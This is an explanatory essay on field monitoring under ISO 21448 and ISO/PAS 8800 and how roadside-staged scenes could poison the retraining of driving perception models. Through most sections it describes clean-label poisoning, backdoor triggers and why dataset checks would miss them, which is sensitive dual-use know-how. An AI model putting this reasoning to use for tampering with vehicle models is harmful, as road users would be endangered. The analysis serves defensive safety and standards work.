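# Field monitoring under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as a way for adversarial data to enter driving models

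## Data from cars in use and the poisoning of training sets

Field monitoring means collecting and evaluating information about cars after their makers have sold them or put them into service. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to monitoring cars that steer and brake by themselves, always or some of the time. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends that standard and an older one about malfunctions to artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

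Carmakers also use the data they collect to retrain the machine-learning models in their cars, so that the next version can handle situations the last one could not. Much of this data comes from public roads, where anyone can park a van or hang up a poster. An attacker might therefore try to teach the models something false from the roadside, without access to the carmaker's computers.

### How a perception model learns

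A perception model is the part of the driving software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian on the left, a lane edge or a red light ahead. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning. They gather recordings, and people or software label each one with the correct answer. Labels for driving data include an object's class, a box around it, an outline of its pixels and its velocity, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the difference between its output and the labels.

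Engineers keep some labelled recordings out of training and use them as a test. The test is reliable only if the two sets are independent, and with driving data they easily overlap. Neighbouring frames of one video may end up in both sets, or both sets may come from the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the measured performance of mapping models fell significantly when researchers separated the training and test locations. Overlap can also hide poisoning, because a model that has come to rely on an odd feature of one street will pass the test if that feature appears in both sets.

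A model trained in this way can be very good on scenes like its training recordings and poor on others. UL, a safety testing and certification company, gives an example in its account of ISO/PAS 8800 in which the training set lacks a certain kind of animal, so the car fails to detect one on the road or mistakes it for something else. In ISO 21448 terms, the animal on the road is the triggering condition, the part of a driving scenario that sets off the dangerous behaviour.

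In *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a traffic-light classifier in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. It classified 99.57% of test images correctly in that town but only 65.51% in a second town. After they retrained it on labelled recordings from the second town, it scored 98.25%. A maker that sells the same car in many countries has an obvious reason to retrain on local recordings too.

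Simulated scenes could fill some of these gaps, and developers use them, particularly for situations too dangerous to create on a road. In their survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) count the difference between simulation and reality as a separate risk and regard validation in real systems as indispensable. A simulator also tends to contain only situations that somebody thought to include, whereas field data, the recordings and reports from cars in use, can show the maker situations that nobody anticipated.

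### The data loop

The routine that connects cars in use to the next training run goes by the names data engine and data flywheel; data loop is the neutral term. It grew up in autonomous driving, as *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) notes, because the industry already had fleets of cars gathering data. Descriptions differ a little in where they draw the lines. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists capturing, selecting, annotating, training, validating and deploying, while the chip maker NVIDIA's version, as *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes it, runs from collecting through selecting, labelling and training to testing. Five steps cover the ground:

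1. Record. A car saves a stretch of sensor data and uploads it, often because a capture rule applies, for example one that fires when the driver overrides the system.
2. Select. Software, with or without engineers looking on, picks out the recordings that seem worth the cost of labelling; companies differ in how they choose.
3. Label. People, automatic labelling models or a mixture of the two mark what each chosen recording shows.
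4. Retrain. Engineers add the new examples to the training set and update the model's weights.
5. Redeploy. The maker tests the new model and sends it to the cars, which go on recording with it.

An attacker would focus on the selection and labelling steps. At the selection step, Abbaspour and colleagues look for recordings that would improve the model where it is weak, and for outliers, meaning recordings unlike the data already collected. A strange scene may therefore be more likely to be selected than an ordinary one, as intended.

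Labelling is a weaker barrier to poisoned data than it may seem. Automatic labelling models make mistakes, and Abbaspour and colleagues observe that human review is slow because nobody can predict where the mistakes will occur. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also consider it impractical to inspect every example in the large datasets on which modern networks depend.

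### Data poisoning, clean labels and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by getting chosen examples into its training data. In the simplest version, an attacker with access to the training files labels photographs of stop signs as speed-limit signs, and a model trained on those files mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs. A person who looks through the pictures will notice the wrong labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that degrading a model's overall performance this way may require corrupting a large share of the examples, and that the damage then shows in ordinary accuracy figures.

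Clean-label poisoning uses only correct labels. Suppose that, in recordings from one town, a blue van stands near a school-crossing light whenever the light is flashing and is absent whenever it is not. Every label, "flashing" or "not flashing", is correct. But training favours whatever predicts the label, and the van predicts it as well as the lamp does. The model may learn to rely on the van and miss the flashing light when the van is absent. Patel and colleagues' attack exploits the difficulty of training a deep network to pick up only the causes of a label and ignore things that merely accompany it.

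NIST considers clean-label poisoning a realistic threat wherever the attacker cannot control the labels, and gives malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus tools then label it. Similarly, an outsider can supply an example to the data loop, and the manufacturer labels it.

A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. Gu and colleagues published the first case for images, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training pictures and relabeled those pictures as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any picture with the patch. On a road, the patch might be a sticky note on a stop sign. The model handles pictures without the trigger normally, so a test on ordinary recordings is unlikely to expose the fault. NIST also reports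 a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data.

Backdoor triggers can be physical objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings that researchers have used against face recognition. Until recently, such attacks needed wrong labels, which human inspection easily catches, but *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) describes experiments on faces and animals that kept the labels correct. An important limitation for roads is that the method makes small computed alterations to the poisoned images, so somebody has to edit the files. In the experiments, objects that the attacker had not intended as triggers also set off the backdoor.

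### Fooling a finished model

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, a better-known attack that changes the input to a finished model. In one well-known experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misread them. The stickers did not change the classifier's weights, so the error disappears when they are removed. Poisoning does change the weights, so its effect remains after the attack ends and reaches every car that receives the software update.

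Evasion can lead to poisoning through the data loop, because a scene that fools a car is the sort of scene its maker wants to record. The attacker does not necessarily gain from this. If the labeller labels a stickered sign correctly, retraining should make the next model harder to fool with those stickers. Engineers do this on purpose in adversarial training, which NIST rates among the most promising defences against evasion. A recording does harm through the training set only if it has a false label, or if its label is true but it still leads the model to learn something false, as with the blue van. A recording might get a false label without any tampering if the scene that deceives the car's model also deceives an automatic labelling model and no person catches the mistake.

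### Batch retraining and learning inside the car

In the data loop, the maker retrains models in batches, and the weights in a car do not change between updates. What the car sees while driving still affects its behaviour, since some models keep a memory of preceding input. Ullrich and colleagues distinguish this from training. In their account, development data determines the weights, and run-time data influences only what the system does with them.

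A car could in principle update its own weights as it drives. This would be online learning in the strict sense, which *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Union site, distinguishes from periodic batch updates. Either method can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it acquires new ones. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the data engine reduces this danger because the maker updates the model offline, then verifies, validates and unit-tests it before deployment. Patel and colleagues call their own experiment "online", but they describe retraining on collected recordings that human experts have labelled.

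Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from conversations with users, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter, which Google continuously updated with new mail. NIST treats these poisoning incidents as evidence of the risks of online learning. Neither incident involved a car, and a car maker has selection, labelling and testing steps between outsiders and the model's weights.

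With batch retraining, one poisoned batch that goes undetected reaches the whole fleet, whereas learning inside a car would corrupt only that car's model. Approval of an earlier version does not help, because retraining changes the weights and, according to Ullrich and colleagues, makes all previous validation obsolete. The tests therefore have to catch the poisoning each time the model is retrained.

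### An attacker who can only arrange scenes

The attacker who matters for field monitoring can only arrange what passing cars record, by placing objects, signs or road users on or beside a public road, and has no access to the maker's computers, files or labellers. A scene arranged so that cars record it is a staged scene. Patel and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, with no digital access to the training set, and an honest human labeller.

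Most writing on the security of driving systems assumes that a poisoner needs more than the ability to alter what a car sees on the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) ranks attacks by the capability they require. Evasion can need as little as a line of sight to the car, while poisoning generally needs privileged access to a data or model pipeline, or long physical proximity to the target hardware. NIST also calls poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker must control part of the training process. A carmaker that retrains on field data weakens this assumption, because its customers' cars may carry an altered scene into the training pipeline.

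A roadside attacker still faces severe limits. They cannot edit pixels or change labels, they do not control the distance, light or camera angle at which a car records the scene, and they will usually not know whether the maker kept the recording. NIST identifies backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control both during training, to plant the fault, and after deployment, to show the cue. This requirement is less of an obstacle for a roadside attacker than for others, because they can attempt both in the same street.

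Operators of industrial plants often retrain the software that detects attacks on their control systems, using data from normal operation, because the plant's signals drift over time. NIST describes how an attacker could imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later overlooks a real attack. A similar attack on a driving model would need a staged roadside scene to survive selection, labelling and testing and still teach the model something false.

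It is harder than it should be to look up what the standards require a maker to do about poisoned data from cars in use. The published preview of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), shows headings for field data collection and for the retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment of AI, but ISO sells the text under them. Readers can't tell from the headings whether the maker must check where a recording came from, or whether someone meant the car to see what it recorded.

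## ISO 21448 and the duty to observe cars in use

ISO also sells ISO 21448, but more of its text is public. The free preview from ISO (2022) contains the introduction, the scope and all the definitions, but only the headings of Clauses 4 to 13. Public knowledge of those clauses comes from people who have read the full text, including engineers at Mercedes-Benz and BMW, university researchers and a consultancy that wrote a guide to it.

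### From a misread sign to a collision

The definitions in the preview form a causal chain. It starts with the triggering condition, a "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off a reaction in the system and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. It does so only where the system has a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in what engineers specified the system to do or a limit on how well the system performs. The vehicle's hazardous behaviour then creates a hazard, a potential source of harm.

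In ISO's example, a car brakes on a highway because its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The functional insufficiency is the system's poor perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance caused the mistake. Nothing in the car is broken, so the event falls outside ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions.

Sudden braking causes harm only if the situation makes it dangerous, such as when another car is following closely, and the people involved fail to get the situation under control. In another of ISO's examples, a highway assistant steers while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident then requires one triggering condition that sends the car along a wrong path, another that keeps the camera from noticing an inattentive driver, and a driver who is inattentive. A person at the roadside could cause the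 first of these but hardly the other two.

An error in one sensor can also leave the car's driving unchanged. If the camera misreads a sign but the radar detects an empty lane, the car may not react. ISO calls the camera's error an output insufficiency, which contributes to hazardous behaviour either alone or in combination with errors elsewhere. A staged scene that causes an error in only one sensor may therefore produce no dangerous event for the maker to investigate.

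### The four scenario areas

Clause 4 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

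Engineers can analyse the scenarios in area 2 and change the system until the risk is acceptable, but they cannot do this for area 3 because its scenarios are still unknown. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that ISO 21448 calls for statistical testing of area 3 to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. They add that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk; one common scenario can pose more risk than many rare ones.

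An annex to the standard shows how the statistics might work for emergency braking, and Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, retell it. The example sets a limit: the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions,

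B = M / A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Engineers can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter. They then work out how far test cars must drive to show that the system meets it, on the assumption that false braking follows a Poisson distribution. Under that assumption, test cars that never brake falsely must cover about three times B before the engineers can be 95% confident.

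The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent and that their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven. Events caused by ordinary signs and weather may fit these assumptions closely enough. False brakings caused by a decoy that someone leaves beside a busy road for a week do not, because they all happen in one place and stop when the decoy is gone. A maker's risk estimate at release is therefore of little use for judging the risk from staged scenes.

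Testing before release has limits even without an attacker. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same calculation for highly automated cars gives test distances too long to drive in practice. Triggering conditions may also have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many conditions that are each very rare. If so, developers might never be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release, even after fixing every hazard they know of, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Customers' cars drive much further than test cars, so field monitoring can keep finding scenarios in area 3 after the sale. Once engineers know of a scenario, it moves to area 2 and they can work on it.

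### What Clause 13 requires

The foreword to ISO 21448 lists Clause 13, on the operation phase, among the main changes of 2022. The 2019 specification that ISO 21448 replaced already had a section on field monitoring, according to *Positive Trust Balance*. In ISO's table of contents, the clause runs from page 55 to page 57, with headings for objectives, general remarks, topics for observation, a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues, and work products, which are the documents a maker must produce as evidence.

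Under the objectives in LHP Engineering Solutions' *The Guide to SOTIF ISO 21448* (2024), the maker must define, before release, a process for monitoring the function in the field. During operation, the maker must carry out that process so that the car stays acceptably safe. Reichenbächer and colleagues also report the requirement to define the process before release.

The general remarks explain why an assessment that was sound at release may need reopening. LHP Engineering Solutions lists three reasons:

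- use on the road reveals a hazard that the developers had not identified;
- it reveals a functional insufficiency or triggering condition that they had not identified;
- something they assumed during development has changed, such as the environment or the traffic rules.

Monitoring also includes checking the risk estimate, according to Betschinske and colleagues, who give this as an example. The check matters because the estimate rests on assumptions like the ones about false braking.

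Reichenbächer and colleagues report that observing highly automated cars in use may require an on-board recorder. It can capture scenarios in which the system made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver took over unexpectedly, or the car entered a minimal risk condition, a state such as a safe stop that the car adopts when it cannot finish the trip. Makers base capture rules on very similar events. An outsider could try to provoke such events, for instance by putting something beside the road that makes cars brake.

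Published accounts give much less detail on how a maker evaluates and resolves an issue. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing the errors of AI in automated driving, issues found during operation go back into the earlier steps of the SOTIF process. LHP Engineering Solutions writes that reviewers in Clause 12, the evaluation before release, check that the means for field monitoring exist and review any safety measures the maker has added or changed because of monitoring. Neither account explains how staff decide what caused an event.

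### Requirements and guidance

Betschinske and colleagues point out that Clauses 5 to 13 are normative. Clause 13 therefore has the same standing as the clauses on design and testing. ISO marks all the annexes as informative, so the emergency-braking calculation in them is only guidance. Within the normative clauses, Reichenbächer and colleagues read "shall" as a requirement and "can" as a recommendation. They explain that a maker complies by achieving each clause's objectives and documenting this in the work products.

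The maker must therefore run a monitoring process, but it has wide freedom over what to record. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe a research project in which software would reduce each drive to a list of actions, such as a car changing lane and then braking, before the car transmits anything. A polynomial with six coefficients describes the movement in each action. The aim is to learn how often each kind of scenario occurs, within limits on storage, bandwidth and personal data. Such a record could not contain a picture of a poster, but it would still include a manoeuvre that someone staged with a real car.

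*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW uses field data. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre in which a car in the fleet brought itself to a minimal risk condition. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, set criteria determine when BMW immediately switches the function off there. A staged scene that stayed in one place and affected many cars would produce such a cluster. Switching the function off protects the passengers whatever the cause, but it also means that someone at the roadside could deprive customers of it.

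BMW also uses field data in design. In a worked example, a car ahead partly blocks the lane about 0.02 times per hour. A simulation puts the probability of injury at 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ each time, so the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, roughly ten times the permitted level. Data from customers' cars shows that the intruding vehicles come from congested traffic in the next lane, so the engineers limit how much faster than that traffic the car may drive. This makes the car safer without retraining a model, and retraining is the subject of ISO/PAS 8800. Field monitoring therefore does not by itself open a path into the training set.

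### Monitoring as a legal duty

A standard binds a manufacturer only where a law or contract makes it binding, but regulators have begun to require monitoring directly. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping already does so, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It will require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. As of early December 2026 it is not yet in force in any country,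 because parties to the underlying agreement have six months to object, counted from a notification that came after the June vote. A regulation adopted this way takes effect on the date in its text for every party that has neither objected nor opted out, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for automated driving systems since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites those rules for the requirement that a system be free from unreasonable risk, and describes in-service monitoring as part of the UN's assessment method.

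### Deliberate acts

The preview contains several passages on deliberate acts, and each leaves something different inside the standard.

| Passage | What it puts outside ISO 21448 | What it keeps inside |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cybersecurity threats; deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, or "feature abuse" | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Definition of misuse | Deliberate alterations of the system; use of the system with the intention to cause harm | Other use that the maker did not intend, for example by an overconfident driver |
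| Overview of causes and standards | Attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities, which belong to ISO/SAE 21434 | Foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants; effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users and passive infrastructure |

Feature abuse is something a user does. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. Someone who puts up a misleading poster beside a road is not using the car's system, so neither the exclusion for feature abuse nor the one for use with harmful intent clearly applies. In the overview of causes, the poster fits best under the vehicle's surroundings, which ISO 21448 covers.

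The final scope of ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats. The 2021 draft used a narrower phrase for this exclusion, "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", which remains in the final standard's overview of causes. The standard defines 34 terms, but "cybersecurity threat" is not one of them. A reader can reasonably argue that the broader phrase covers a deliberate attack on a car's perception, or that it means only attacks on computers and networks.

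### Whether the cause matters

A triggering condition is defined by its effect. In the misread-sign example, a sign that leads to false braking satisfies the definition whether the highway authority, an advertiser or an attacker put it up. An analyst can therefore identify a triggering condition correctly without asking who caused it.

Intent does matter, though, when the triggering condition is misuse by the driver, because the definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm. The standard's scope also excludes cybersecurity threats, even those that fit the definition of a triggering condition. But an analyst can apply that exclusion only if they already know or suspect that somebody acted deliberately, and a recording of false braking may contain no sign of that.

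A method from the car supplier Bosch shows how the question can go unasked in practice. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) searched around 20,000 instances of lidar data, mostly from European highways, for new triggering conditions. Lidar measures distance with laser light. Experts first drew a network of the conditions they expected to make the system miss objects, such as one object hiding another, and the researchers estimated its probabilities from training data. They then used a statistical test to find scenes in the test data that fitted the network badly. With a threshold of 5%, for example, about 5% of the instances in a scene should fall below the threshold if the network is right, so a scene with a larger share needs a closer look.

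Experts classified each of these scenes as either an acceptable random occurrence or the result of a new triggering condition. If they identified a new condition, they added it to the network and tested whether the network then fitted the data better, which requires labelled data on that condition. The method has no category for staged scenes. That is reasonable in a study of lidar's ordinary limits, but a manufacturer that applied the method to field data could record an attacker's prop as a legitimate triggering condition and then look for more examples of it.

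Recording the prop is the right response for safety. A car that brakes for a picture has a real weakness, whatever the person who displayed it intended, and the next picture may be there by accident. The danger is in how the maker uses the recording, particularly if it goes into a training set with a wrong label.

The effect-based definition also excludes some poisoning. The blue van that stands near a flashing school-crossing light does not make any passing car misbehave, so it is not yet a triggering condition. It becomes one only after retraining, when the new model relies on the van and misses a flashing light without it. Monitoring for dangerous events would detect the attack no earlier than this. To get the original recordings collected, the attacker would need either a capture rule that does not depend on misbehaviour or a second trick to cause misbehaviour.

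### The exclusion as a division of labour

One reason to leave security out of ISO 21448 is that another standard covers it. The 2021 draft stated that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour that needs to be addressed, and that the document did not consider them. The overview of causes names ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks and ISO 26262 for malfunctions. A single document covering everything would also be hard to use, and safety engineers are seldom trained to investigate attackers.

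Engineers do divide the work this way. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a complete safety argument for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. They left out security because they read the SOTIF standard, then still a draft, as explicitly excluding antagonistic attacks. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification on the safety of automated driving systems, treats field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring as separate parts. The paper itself groups both under operational monitoring.

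The reply is convincing for an attack that leaves traces in a car's computers, because security staff have something to find. A staged scene reaches the maker as an ordinary road recording, through the process that safety engineers run. For the division to work, one of those engineers has to suspect that the scene was staged and pass it to security staff, and the scene has to count as an attack under ISO/SAE 21434. None of the published accounts of Clause 13 mentions such a handover. The subclause on evaluating and resolving issues may contain one. If it does not, the committee could add one, as ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

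## ISO/PAS 8800 and retraining on field data

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, applies once a maker decides to retrain a model on what its cars have recorded. One way to judge its checks is to follow a single recording through them, from the road to the next software update. The example used here shows the blue van parked by a flashing school-crossing light and is correctly labeled "flashing".

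ISO charges for the text of the clauses, but *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of the requirements on data and testing. Hawkins is a senior lecturer at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. Public accounts of Clause 14, on operation, and Clause 15, on development tools, are much less detailed.

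### What the document adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need a correct picture of the car's surroundings, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related AI whatever its function. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which only ISO/PAS 8800 covers. For functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

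ISO/PAS 8800 also adds a reference lifecycle for AI safety, a testing strategy, and guidance on managing data and on activities during operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the overall effect as a shift in safety focus from implementation to data and tooling. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the data provisions also cover semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, so the data need not have labels.

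ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that applications of AI vary too widely, and the state of the art changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Instead, the maker builds an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI in a particular car is safe enough. In their Gothenburg master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) count 49 binding requirements in Clauses 7 to 15. They point out that such requirements state what a maker must achieve but rarely how. A maker could therefore analyse its data thoroughly and satisfy its assessor without ever considering an attacker.

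### From the road to the decision to retrain

Clause 14 has headings for field data collection (14.7), field risk evaluation (14.8.1), countermeasures (14.8.2), and the retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment of AI (14.8.3). These sections are on pages 103 to 106, while the safety analysis of datasets in Clause 11 takes about six pages. Published accounts supply only some of the detail that the Clause 14 headings don't give.

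*What is ISO/PAS 8800 Standard?*, an article by the consultancy LHP, lists five kinds of dataset. Three are for development (training, validation and test data), one is the data the system meets in real operation, and one is the data the maker collects after release to monitor performance. If a maker keeps its field monitoring data separate from its training data, somebody has to decide to move the van recording into the training data, and could ask then how the scene came about. The article gives no conditions for such a move.

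Hawkins reports a requirement that the maker define its dataset lifecycle so that the dataset can develop iteratively, taking into account any insufficiencies observed after deployment. A maker that conforms must therefore be able to change its training data in response to experience on the road. As Hawkins words it, the requirement covers what the dataset lacks but not where the data that fills the gap comes from.

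Field risk evaluation would probably not flag the van, because no car misbehaved. The recording would reach the training set only because the maker wanted more examples of school-crossing lights. Staff would notice a poster that makes cars brake, but they can rate how dangerous and how frequent such events are without learning that somebody staged them.

Retraining is only one possible countermeasure. According to Hawkins, one objective of the design phase is to find architectural measures for functional insufficiencies discovered after release. In his example of a road sign detector, a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and the system can weigh a detected stop sign against the car's GPS position. An attacker cannot choose which countermeasure the maker uses. If the maker handles a false stop sign with one of these measures, it improves the car without adding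 the recording to its training set, so the recording cannot poison the model.

If the maker does retrain, engineers review the assurance argument. In the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld reproduce, engineers evaluate the argument at key transitions and return to the safety requirements if it no longer holds. Their thesis has little on how this works for cars already on the road, because their guidance covers only Clauses 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12.

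### The dataset lifecycle

Clause 11 gives datasets a lifecycle similar to that of software, and Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe it as a V. On the way down, engineers write requirements for the dataset, design it, and then collect and label the data. On the way up, they verify that the dataset meets its requirements and validate that it suits its purpose. They then maintain the dataset for as long as it is in use. During the requirements, design and collection stages, they also carry out safety analysis to find dataset insufficiencies, meaning faults or gaps in the data that could make the AI unsafe.

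The document also names properties that a safe dataset should have. Abbaspour and colleagues list accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They take integrity to mean controls against corruption and processing errors, which would not keep out poisoned data such as the van recording, because the file is intact. The recording also meets their definition of correctness, that the data correspond to the intended real-world phenomenon, because the light was flashing and the van was there.

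Checking representativeness is more promising. It involves analyzing whether the data are skewed compared with the conditions in which the car will drive. In real traffic, vans also park beside crossing lights that are not flashing, so the data are skewed, but an analyst will find this only by comparing how often vans appear beside flashing and non-flashing lights. Traceability helps after somebody discovers the fraud. If the maker can reconstruct which recordings went into which model, it can find and remove everything from one street.

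#### Safety analysis

Hawkins reports that the lifecycle must include analyses to identify potential insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate safety requirements. An attacker who arranges scenes could count as a root cause under that wording. Whether an analysis identifies such an attacker depends on the method and the people doing it. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four analysis methods.

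In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. Applying "no" might reveal that the dataset has no pedestrians at night. These three words wouldn't lead an analyst to the van, because nothing in the data is missing or wrong. The classical list of guidewords, which comes from the chemical industry, also includes "as well as", which might lead an analyst to ask what else appears whenever the light flashes.

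Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard, such as a missed flashing light, and works back to its causes. It could identify "too few flashing lights without a van" as a cause if an analyst thinks of that branch. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a fault in one component to its consequences. One version examines how data are collected and labelled, and could easily include a row for "an outsider arranged the scene". System-theoretic process analysis examines how the parts of a system control one another, including how data drive the training of a model. It seems the best suited to attacks through the data loop, though Abbaspour and colleagues warn that it requires expertise and produces many scenarios to rank. All of these methods depend on expert judgement, and a team of safety engineers will mostly imagine accidents rather than attacks.

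#### Requirements

Hawkins writes five example requirements for his road-sign dataset. Applied to the school-crossing light, they would treat the staged recordings like this:

| Requirement in Hawkins's example | Result for recordings of the blue van |
|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's own camera | Pass: customers' cars recorded them |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Pass: the light is a real one, and the van is not a sign |
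| Each box contains the whole sign | Pass: the labeller drew it correctly |
| Every kind of sign has an equal number of samples | Pass: more examples of a rare light are welcome |
| Samples exist for each viable combination of weather, lighting, obstruction and damage | Pass: parked vehicles are not on the list |

The requirement for balance helps the attacker. Hawkins observes that the samples most important for safety tend to be rare in naturally gathered data, so developers have to make sure they have enough. A maker with 30 genuine recordings of a flashing crossing light will want more, and if it adds ten staged ones, they make up a quarter of the class.

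Completeness could in principle catch the van, because a complete dataset would show the flashing light both with and without it. But covering every combination of conditions is hard. Hawkins's list has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage, which gives up to 1,728 combinations. His dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of about 1,200 per kind. One more yes-or-no feature, such as a parked van, would double the number of combinations, and an attacker can choose from thousands of objects.

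Developers fill such gaps with artificial data. Hawkins uses simple mathematical models to add fog to existing images and generative AI to add glare and rain, then checks a random sample of the results. If the original image contains the van, each foggy or rainy copy will too, giving the staged scene more weight in training than the attacker could have achieved on the road alone.

#### Verification, validation and maintenance

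Verification compares the dataset with its written requirements. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. In another, no annotated pedestrian may be more than 70% hidden, so 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. These tests are good at finding pipeline mistakes, but they cannot find a problem that no requirement covers, and the staged recordings would pass them all.

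Hawkins uses trained staff to label the images, mostly by hand, and checks random samples of their work. This is a sensible defence against wrong labels, but it does not protect against adversarial scenes that are labelled correctly.

In validation, engineers check whether the dataset is suitable for its intended use, and this depends more on their imagination. Abbaspour and colleagues describe error guessing, in which experts use experience to anticipate failures. In their example, a vision system mistakes shadows for obstacles, and the experts would add simulated scenes to the test data. An expert who had read about poisoning could likewise add scenes of a crossing light with and without vehicles beside it.

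Maintenance keeps the dataset up to date as roads and models change. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend watching for shifts between the training data and what cars now encounter, for instance by measuring the distance between the two in a network's internal features, tracking the model's confidence, or using detectors for inputs unlike anything in training. An ordinary van would trigger none of these. A bizarre prop might, but the normal response to an unfamiliar scene is to collect more recordings of it. Comparing each new batch with the previous one is more promising, because a sudden run of similar recordings from a single crossing would stand out if the software counts recordings by location.

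### Testing the retrained model

In Hawkins's example, the developers save computation by starting with a network that already worked in an autonomous truck and adapting its weights to the new task. If a maker builds each version on the last, a backdoor could survive in the weights after the maker has deleted the recordings that introduced it. Traceability would therefore have to cover both a model's data and the earlier models it was built from.

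According to Hawkins, the verification requirements oblige the maker to provide evidence for confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties. This seems to cover backdoors, since a backdoor is unintended functionality. Whether verification would find one depends on the test cases. Hawkins lists four methods from ISO 26262 for deriving them: analysis of the requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing.

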